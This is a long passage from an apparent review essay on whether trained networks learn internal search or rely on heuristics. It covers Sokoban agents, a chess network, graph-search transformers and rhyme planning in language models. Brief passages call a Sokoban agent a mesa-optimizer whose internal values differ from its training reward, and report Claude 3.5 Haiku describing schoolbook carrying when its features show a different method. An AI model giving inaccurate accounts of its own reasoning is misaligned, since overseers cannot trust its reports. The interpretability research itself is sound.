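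Networks often learn simple statistical patterns first. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that image networks first learn differences between the averages of each class, and only later how features vary together. Early in training, language models develop a small subnetwork that predicts each token from the one before it. The paper notes that networks may be learning the most common patterns first, and that these often happen to be simple.

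If a simple pattern is good enough, a network may never learn a harder one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other always had a one and a truck. Many kinds of network learned to use only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. A heuristic that works on all the training examples could similarly keep a network from learning a planner.

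More data can change which pattern a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted when this should happen by treating learning as compression. A solution's total length for n training examples is

bits to describe the solution + n × average bits of error per example

If a complex solution needs 9,000 more bits than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 90,000 examples.

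The researchers tested this on handwritten digits that the network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was a better one. Small watermarks gave further information, but a network could use them only by memorising many random patterns. In one set of tests, networks trained on little data used colour, and those trained on more used shape. In another set, networks switched from shape to the watermarks as the data increased. Across all the tests, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

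This is good evidence that networks learn more complex solutions when these improve their predictions enough, but much weaker evidence that they favour search. Marty and colleagues measured a solution's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it, so a search program of a few lines would count as complex if gradient descent had trouble finding it. The watermark tests also show that more data can lead a network to memorise more special cases.

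General solutions don't have to involve search either. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes networks trained on mixtures of related tasks, such as fitting straight lines to examples. The networks learned two kinds of predictor, one tied to the tasks they had seen and one suited to the whole range those tasks came from. For fitting lines, even the general predictor can use a formula instead of comparing possible answers.

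The preference for simple patterns also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer method, in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first and adds weaker ones one at a time. The Muon-like method learns them all at the same speed, so it lacks this particular preference for simplicity.

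We therefore need to define "simple" before using it to support either side. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures of simplicity, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any predictor favours simplicity by some measure. The compression argument requires a bias towards short programs, but most of the experiments only show that gradient descent is biased towards patterns that are common, strong or easy to learn.

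### Shallow search guided by heuristics

A network can combine a limited search with a heuristic or stored estimates, instead of using a complete table or an exhaustive search. In the four-action example, a program with a heuristic that always picks out the two most promising actions evaluates only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If it keeps three actions at each step, it evaluates 59,049. It could also search all four actions for only eight steps and use a stored estimate of how good each final situation is, which takes 65,536 evaluations. All three fit under the cap of 100,000.

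These programs are longer than the pure search program because they have to store the heuristic or the estimates, but they could still be far shorter than the table. Much of Vendrov's objection also doesn't apply to them, since a small search takes little computation away from the policy that guides it. A reader commenting on Vendrov's essay predicted that networks would eventually learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov thought they might already be doing something similar, but would not call a process very search-like if it relied almost entirely on its heuristics.

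Guided search is also easier for gradient descent to reach. A network that already ranks moves well can start by checking one likely reply to its top-ranked move, which may be enough to prevent some mistakes. Training can then extend the search gradually, as long as each extension improves the network's choices more than using the same layers for something else would.

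## Game-playing networks that learned to plan

Researchers can test whether training produces a search like this by examining the internals of trained networks. Games are useful for this because researchers can usually work out what a good plan would be. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

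### An agent without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels using only reward. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost a little for each move. It was given no simulator or search routine, unlike the agents that researchers gave a planner and taught when to use it.

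The most reliable design had three layers and ran through them three times before each move, which gives nine serial steps. It also kept its internal activity from one move to the next. Each layer held a separate set of numbers for every square of the grid and updated them from the neighbouring squares. After a billion moves of training, the networks solved these shares of new levels:

| Network | Parameters | Levels solved |
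|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three layers run three times | 2.0 million | 99% |
| Large feedforward network | 52.6 million | 96% |
| Small feedforward network | 2.1 million | 92% |
| Network with a built-in, learned simulator | 7.8 million | 84% |
| Recurrent, without the grid layout | 2.2 million | 74% |

The large feedforward network had 27 layers, so it could take three times as many serial steps per move as the winning recurrent agent. But it started afresh at every move, while the recurrent agent could continue an unfinished computation and so run up to 270 layers in sequence over a level of 30 moves.

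Guez and colleagues also compared three ways of using nine steps per move. A single layer run nine times did worse than three layers run three times. Nine different layers run once each learned more slowly at first than the three-layer version but ended up about equal, and they solved more of the harder levels (94% against 91.5%). Repeating layers within a move was therefore not essential, though all three versions kept their memory between moves.

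More thinking time helped even after training. When the researchers made an agent wait for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The recurrent network without the grid layout did not benefit from the extra time.

Guez and colleagues took this as a sign of planning because they defined planning by what an agent does rather than how it works. That definition is too broad for our question, because the maze solver that filled in dead ends also improved with more repetitions, without ever comparing routes.

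### Reading a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers trained an agent with three layers and three internal steps on 250 million moves, then tested whether it met each requirement.

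They began with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and had just 160 parameters, so it could do little computation of its own. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Their predictions across the grid formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

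The researchers then watched these routes develop. Some grew forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, with several growing at once, a pattern known as parallel bidirectional search. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 more internal steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved steadily.

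Finally, the researchers tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels with a short route and a long one. At each step they added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and at first they also added the pattern for a move towards the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts. In levels where it had to push a box the long way, it did so in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing a box.

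Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to think. So the plans and the ability to benefit from thinking time emerged together, which would be a surprising coincidence if the agent did not use the plans.

There is strong evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker and rests on selected examples of the agent dropping a bad route.

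Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent to study, without internet access or the original results. On average, the team recovered 76% of the original paper's 11 main findings. It did best at finding readable predictions of future moves and less well at interventions, and it did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. Other AI research systems given the same task recovered less than 20% of the findings, so the result depends heavily on which research system is used.

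### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and tested it on much harder levels. Their probe could predict more than 90% of the agent's box pushes 50 moves ahead. When they altered the planned direction of a push, the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49% of cases. When they tried all three other directions, at least one worked in 82% of cases. The change seemed to fail mainly when the new push would have trapped the box, though the researchers note that they altered only one square, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the change.

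Six steps of thinking time raised the agent's success rate by 4.7% and helped it avoid greedy mistakes. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early and blocked the rest.

The agent had also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves of a level. Each move reduced its score by 0.1 points, and finishing added 10. A circle of four moves therefore increases the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

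Several results suggest that most of these circles were for thinking:

- The accuracy of the plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per move during circles and 0.60 at comparable moments outside them.
- Six steps of forced waiting at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers trained agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, the agents replaced many of their circles with waiting.

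When computation per move was limited, this agent spread its planning over several moves rather than relying on heuristics, despite a small penalty for the delay. Even a version with one layer that ran once per move formed plans and acted on them.

The benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million moves of training. It kept growing on hard levels until about 200 million moves, but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was developing better heuristics for when to think. It may also have needed less planning on familiar kinds of level, as overtrained rats need less planning to press a lever.

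The researchers were confident that the agent had plans but doubted that it searched for the best of several. They could not find a number inside the network that scored each plan. They also compared the agent with A*, a standard search method that repeatedly extends the partial solution with the shortest estimated total length. The thinking time the agent needed for a level did not correlate with the number of positions A* examined.

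The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search, because a network can extend many routes at once. If activity spreads one square at a time from both ends, a route of 12 squares takes six rounds, no matter how many other routes the network is extending. Thinking time should then depend more on the length of the solution than on the number of alternative routes. The levels that needed more thinking time did have longer solutions.

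### How the circuit extends and prunes a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the connections that build the plan. The network's three layers contain 96 maps of the grid in total, and 59 of these store planned movements. In one such map, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 maps carried over from the previous move lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

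A plan starts with activity on the squares next to boxes, targets and the agent. Connections between neighbouring squares then extend it, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Connections that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only where it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route that runs into them and erases it, leaving room for another route.

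If the network represents two directions for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target. Both routes appeared at first, but within two moves only one remained. When the researchers cut the suppressing connections, both remained. The network keeps separate maps for later moves, so two boxes can pass through the same square at different times without their plans interfering. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

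The network comes closer to internal search than the 2024 results suggested, because it generates alternatives, rejects those that fail and selects one. Part of Vendrov's objection that search needs too much memory also doesn't apply, because the network represents all its routes on the same maps instead of storing each one separately, as a program that lists complete plans must.

The network may also represent a goal that the plan serves. Some of the maps mark the targets, and the activity on a route behaves somewhat like an estimate of its value. Targets strengthen this activity, obstacles weaken it, and the network chooses the option where it is strongest. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post announcing the agent's release, had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is one.

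The researchers also found a small difference between the agent's values and the training reward. Training penalised every move, but the activity on a route doesn't weaken as the route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box and the target first. They used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

The label "mesa-optimizer" fits only loosely, because it requires an objective represented inside the network. This network seems to encode the aim of getting boxes to targets partly in the connections that build routes, without separately scoring complete plans. Wentworth's general-purpose search could also serve a different aim, such as clearing boxes out of a corridor, but none of these experiments tested whether this circuit could.

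### Lookahead in a chess network

Sokoban agents are small, and researchers chose the game because it demands planning. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is a leading chess program that volunteers built to win games. Its network plays well even without the program's separate search algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in one forward pass.

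They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move. They dropped those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela's network could not, and kept about 22,500. In these puzzles they looked for signs of the player's second move, which is the third move counting both players' turns.

The researchers first changed each board slightly, in a way that affected Leela's network but hardly affected the weaker one. They then copied the activity on one square from the changed board into the network's run on the original board. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would end typically lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of this effect on a logarithmic scale.

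The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They set the strength of this connection to zero, leaving about 1.5 million similar ones unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gave the correct move. A probe could read the third move from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

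Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they showed that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. An early reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputed that the network searches. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, then found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh seemed close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had processed both. But the mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent would recapture on the square of the first move.

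The network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela chose its moves by tree search, so its training rewarded it for predicting the results of a search. The network is therefore good evidence that 15 layers can do some of a search's work, but weaker evidence that rewarding a network for winning would lead it to look ahead. The Sokoban agents are better evidence for that because they had no search to imitate.

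### When a heuristic overrules the lookahead

A network can find the right move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

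The lookahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and blocking the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified still made the correct move less likely. In 63% of the puzzles, the right move ranked first until the last stage of processing.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a learned preference for safe play. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Making the network give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 72% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 more but missed 129 it had solved before.

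When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective did not reward these mistakes. Caution about sacrifices presumably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, and the network carries it over to the rare positions where a sacrifice is correct. So even when a network looks ahead, a heuristic can determine its final move.

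### Foraging agents with weaker evidence

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares. The agents could see only 9 × 11 squares at a time, and had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Each life took place in a new landscape. The agents first explored in widening loops, much as some insects do, and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents without memory did much worse.

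The researchers could estimate an agent's past and future positions from its internal activity, and they describe the behaviour as planning-like. By the standard of Bush and colleagues, this is partial evidence for the first requirement and little evidence for the others. An agent walking east will be farther east in 20 steps, so its activity can predict its future position without containing a plan. An agent that remembered a location and habitually headed for it would also return directly. The researchers also trained some agents to track their own position, which makes location easier to read from their activity. They did not alter a supposed plan to see whether the agent would follow the new one.

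### The conditions under which planning developed

| | Sokoban agents | Chess network | Foraging agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between moves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variety | 900,000 levels | Positions from many games | A new landscape in each life |
| Errors | Often irreversible | Often irreversible | Sometimes fatal |
| Source of training signal | Rewards | Results of a tree search | Rewards |
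| Evidence for planning | Probes, plan formation, interventions, circuit | Probes and interventions | Behaviour and estimates of future position |

Recurrence helps a network plan but isn't necessary. Leela's network looks ahead without it, and both Sokoban teams found that a feedforward agent also had plans that guided its moves. But a network without memory has to fit all its planning into one forward pass.

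Variety in the training levels seems more important. Guez and colleagues trained some agents on only 10,000 levels. The success rate of the agent with three layers and three internal steps was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a small agent with one layer and one step, the gap was 33.5 points, which suggests that it relied much more on memorised responses. Limited size and computation may therefore favour heuristics when situations repeat, even though the small design learned to plan when it trained on 900,000 levels. With only 1,000 levels, agents did worse even on the levels they had trained on, perhaps because there were too few easy levels to start learning from.

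Training must also last long enough. Bush and colleagues used 250 million moves, which amount to at least 2 million attempts at levels, because each attempt lasts at most 120 moves. Irreversible errors probably matter too, since a greedy first push can ruin the attempt. But nobody in these studies trained the same agent on a version of Sokoban in which it could also pull boxes, so we can't separate their effect from that of the game's other difficulties.

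The layout of the network may matter as much as any of these conditions. The successful Sokoban agents had a set of numbers for every square and connections between neighbouring squares, so a route could grow one useful square at a time. Gradient descent can build such a planner in small steps. The recurrent network without this layout had about as many parameters and the same number of internal steps but solved only 74% of the levels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

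## Looking ahead inside language models

Language models are a harder test than the Sokoban agents of whether training produces internal search. The Sokoban agents could extend a route one square at a time because their layers had the same layout as the board, but a language model has no such map. It learns mostly by predicting the next word in human-written text, and it has to use the same layers for any plan it forms as for everything else it does.

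### How far a fixed number of layers can look

A language model processes the tokens in its input in parallel. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets each token's position take in information from earlier positions, but only what the layers below have computed there. What the tenth layer computes about one word can therefore reach later words only from the eleventh layer upwards. This limits the number of dependent steps inside the network to the number of layers, however long the text is. A Sokoban agent could pass an unfinished plan back to its first layer at the next move, but a language model can do this only by writing a token and reading it again.

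If a network followed one step of a path per layer, ten layers could look at most ten steps ahead. Joining paths is much faster. Suppose one position records that A leads to C in two steps, and another records that C leads to E in two. A single layer can combine them and record that A leads to E in four steps. The next layer can reach eight steps, and the one after that sixteen.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used this doubling in a proof. Their networks look for a path through a directed graph, which is a set of points with one-way links between them. The network writes down the points it visits and follows *depth-first search*. It keeps moving to points it hasn't visited, and steps back to try another branch when it reaches a dead end. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a certain distance. With k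 layers (three or more), the network can look ahead

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

The first layer copies the two ends of each link into one place, the second collects each point's neighbours, and the last chooses the move. Each of the k − 3 layers between the second and the last doubles the distance. The extra 1 is the step to the neighbour.

| Layers | Layers that double the distance | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
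| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 33 |
| 10 | 7 | 129 |

By this formula, a model with 126 layers, such as Llama 3.1 405B, has far more depth than it needs for any graph that fits in its context. Width is a tighter limit, because the construction needs room at each position for every point in the graph.

The construction also answers only a yes-or-no question, so the network may take a long route when a shorter one exists. Google Research distinguishes graph problems that benefit greatly from parallel operations, such as checking whether two points are connected, from those that benefit little, such as finding the shortest path. It calls the second group search. Depth may therefore limit some kinds of planning much more than the table suggests. Finally, every position in this construction can read every other, but positions in most language models can read only earlier ones.

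### Finding the search during training

The look-ahead result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi also proved a result about learning, but only for a two-layer network without the look-ahead. They fixed the first layer in advance and trained part of the second. Every training example used the same small graph with its points relabelled, and showed each step of a depth-first search, including the steps back from dead ends. After this training, the network could search any graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

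The network therefore learned to search from complete demonstrations of searching, which are rare in ordinary text. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had tried something closer to learning from results. They gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to predict the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

Success depended heavily on the training graphs. Randomly generated graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on 883 million of these examples did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then generated graphs in which every distance up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A network trained on these was almost perfect. The researchers traced how information moved through its attention and found that it joined paths much as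 the doubling method does, for every point in the graph at once.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. Even with good training data, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Networks with more parameters did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out its search one step at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled on larger graphs. All these networks were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

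Later work suggests one reason for the trouble. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that judge whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The network learns the exact method from training graphs within this limit, but from graphs beyond it, it learns a heuristic based on how many links each point has, presumably because well-connected points are more likely to be connected to each other. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact method too.

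This is some of the most direct evidence on how limited computation affects what a network learns. The same network learns a general procedure or a heuristic depending on whether most of its training problems fit within its depth. The shape of the graphs also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy on grids but poor results on new graphs made of separate chains.

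### Five steps ahead, but not six

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested large language models on star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead out from a centre, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at the target. The branches look alike near the centre, so no shortcut can beat guessing. The researchers trained each model on a single branch length and gave it feedback only on its final answer.

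| Model | Greatest distance at which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples but no extra training | 7 |

Lack of depth does not explain these results. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, and adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Large models did much better than the small one when there were many branches, but only slightly better when the branches were long.

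The hard part is discovering the method. Models trained on distances of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on a distance of five had some success at distances up to eight. The small transformer first learned to output any neighbour of the centre, a heuristic that does no better than chance. It then either learned the complete method or memorised its training examples.

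This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described. A network that can trace four of six links gets no better results than one that can trace none. Saparov and colleagues included short distances in their training data, which let their networks extend a simple method step by step. Xu and colleagues deliberately left short distances out. Ordinary text presumably contains problems of many lengths, so models trained on it may have higher limits than those in the table.

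Changing the training method may also help. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes models that run their hidden activity several steps forward before choosing a token. These models did better than conventionally trained ones on planning puzzles such as Sudoku.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Path-finding tasks show what a model can learn when a problem demands look-ahead, while writing verse shows whether a model looks ahead without being trained specifically to do so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

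The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. To check, they built a substitute for parts of the model that is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Changing these features in the original model changed what it wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The intervention worked only at the line break.

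This is good evidence that Haiku can choose a word in advance and then write towards it, but it is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the features to show a plan.

### Forward and backward planning

As with the foraging agents, being able to predict a model's later output from its internal activity doesn't show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore defines planning by what a representation causes. In *forward planning*, the model represents a word or concept in advance, and this representation causes the model to produce it later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that prepare for it. Under this definition,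 a model is planning only if it does both.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and goes on to write "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin", which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backward from "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to pick the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". They traced the features that led to each choice in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, the middle two improved with size, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required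 it.

The smaller models failed even though they could work out the ending. In a similar task, a model had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and some smaller models could calculate the answer but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, planning features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely but hardly affected sentences that needed "a". Where a model had failed to choose "an", making the planning features five times as active greatly improved its performance, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These two models seem to have had the beginnings of the same mechanism, but far fewer of their planning features were active when they failed.

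The choice between "a" and "an" suggests how a model can combine planning with heuristics. Since "a" is much more common, a model that always writes it is usually right. The word the model plans to write after the article matters only when this default would be wrong, which is also when planning is most useful.

One objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word and write it without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar planning features. But in both tasks the model looked only one word past the one it was writing, a much shorter distance than in Haiku's couplet.

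### Little preparation for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen models 985 opening lines of couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. To test for forward planning, they weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The largest model then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influenced a word it wrote much later.

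The researchers tested for backward planning by removing the last word of each second line. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, it should have finished the altered line with that rhyme more often than the original line. But it reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. The model had changed its wording, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the ending.

The larger models sometimes planned a few words ahead. For instance, a feature for "night" might become active just before the model wrote "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning as piecemeal, because the mechanism behind "an accountant" differed from the one behind rhymes, and they found no general planner used for both.

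Hanna and Ameisen explain this by arguing that planning is hard to learn. A model has to learn to represent a target and, separately for each kind of task, how to prepare for it. It may learn to plan only after training has exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss. Ordinary training on text also shields a model from the consequences of its mistakes. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still starts from the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own error. A Sokoban agent that pushed a box into a corner had to continue from that position. Hanna and Ameisen expect that models trained by reward on their own output may face more pressure to plan.

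### A rhyme that is present but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters to find where they represent an upcoming rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the word after it.

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in any other model. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme in most of the other models, so those models evidently retrieved the rhyme sound from that word rather than from the line break.

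In Gemma, information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five small attention units, called heads, accounted for about 90% of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is large. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not use the line break.

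Looking back at the rhyme word takes less computation than planning ahead. The first line is still in the context, so a model can wait until the rhyme is due and then match the sound. Verse may therefore require less planning than it seems to.

There is reason for caution about studies that rely on probes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models while they wrote out their reasoning. Probes given five guesses could predict each of the next two steps more than half the time. They could predict farther ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, where later steps are easy to predict without a plan.

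### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The best evidence for collections of heuristics in language models comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models completing problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

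Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell within a certain range. The researchers could classify 91% of the important neurons in this way. The model answers 158 because many of these neurons make that number more likely at once, though none of them determines the answer alone.

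Switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. When the model made a mistake, it had relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed another model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. At the earliest stage they examined, the rules already produced most of the model's correct answers, and the model gradually added more rules after that. They found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method, or that a general method took over later.

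Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of a journal volume. A heuristic can therefore be useful in a wide range of situations.

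The arithmetic result shows that training can settle on a large set of approximate rules even when a short exact procedure exists. This weakens the argument that a preference for compact programs will lead language models to search. The result is less informative about search itself, because adding two numbers by the schoolbook method involves no comparison of alternatives, so a model that uses partial rules instead is not replacing search with heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues note, as a qualification, that their models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn the schoolbook method more easily.

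### Holding a target and comparing futures

A model that represents "rabbit" before it writes a line has a target, but internal search also requires comparing alternatives.

Among these results, Saparov and colleagues' small transformers come closest to doing so. They compute which points in the graph can be reached from each point, then choose a next step from which the goal is reachable. This estimate of reachability is only a yes or no, but it distinguishes good options from bad ones. However, these networks only found paths, and they needed carefully balanced training data.

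The star-shaped graphs are weaker evidence than they appear. Only one path leads back from the target to the centre, and when the small transformer succeeded, its attention was concentrated on that path. A model that traces a single path backwards solves a multi-step problem without comparing branches.

Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit", so it had alternatives to compare. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering several possibilities, but their experiments do not show that the model predicted the line each word would lead to and chose the better one. "Rabbit" may have had more support because the first line mentions a carrot. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit", which shows that a second candidate was available but not that the model had compared the two. In the Qwen and Gemma experiments, the models represented a word or a sound, and nothing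 in the results suggests a comparison.

The chess puzzles with two promising lines suggest a way to test for internal search in language models. Researchers could find a prompt with two plausible endings, disrupt the model's representation of what one ending leads to, and see whether the model switches to the other. None of these studies of language models did this.

These studies also leave most of each model unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In the Qwen models, the planning features carried only a small part of the influence on the choice between "a" and "an". Haiku dates from October 2024, and the largest Qwen model whose features Hanna and Ameisen traced has 14 billion parameters, so larger and newer models may plan more.

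The failure to find search in language models is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there. The method behind the Haiku and Qwen results takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain why a model moves information from one position to another. It could miss search that takes place in attention, as the search in the small path-finding transformers did.

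## Search written out as text, and the price of tokens

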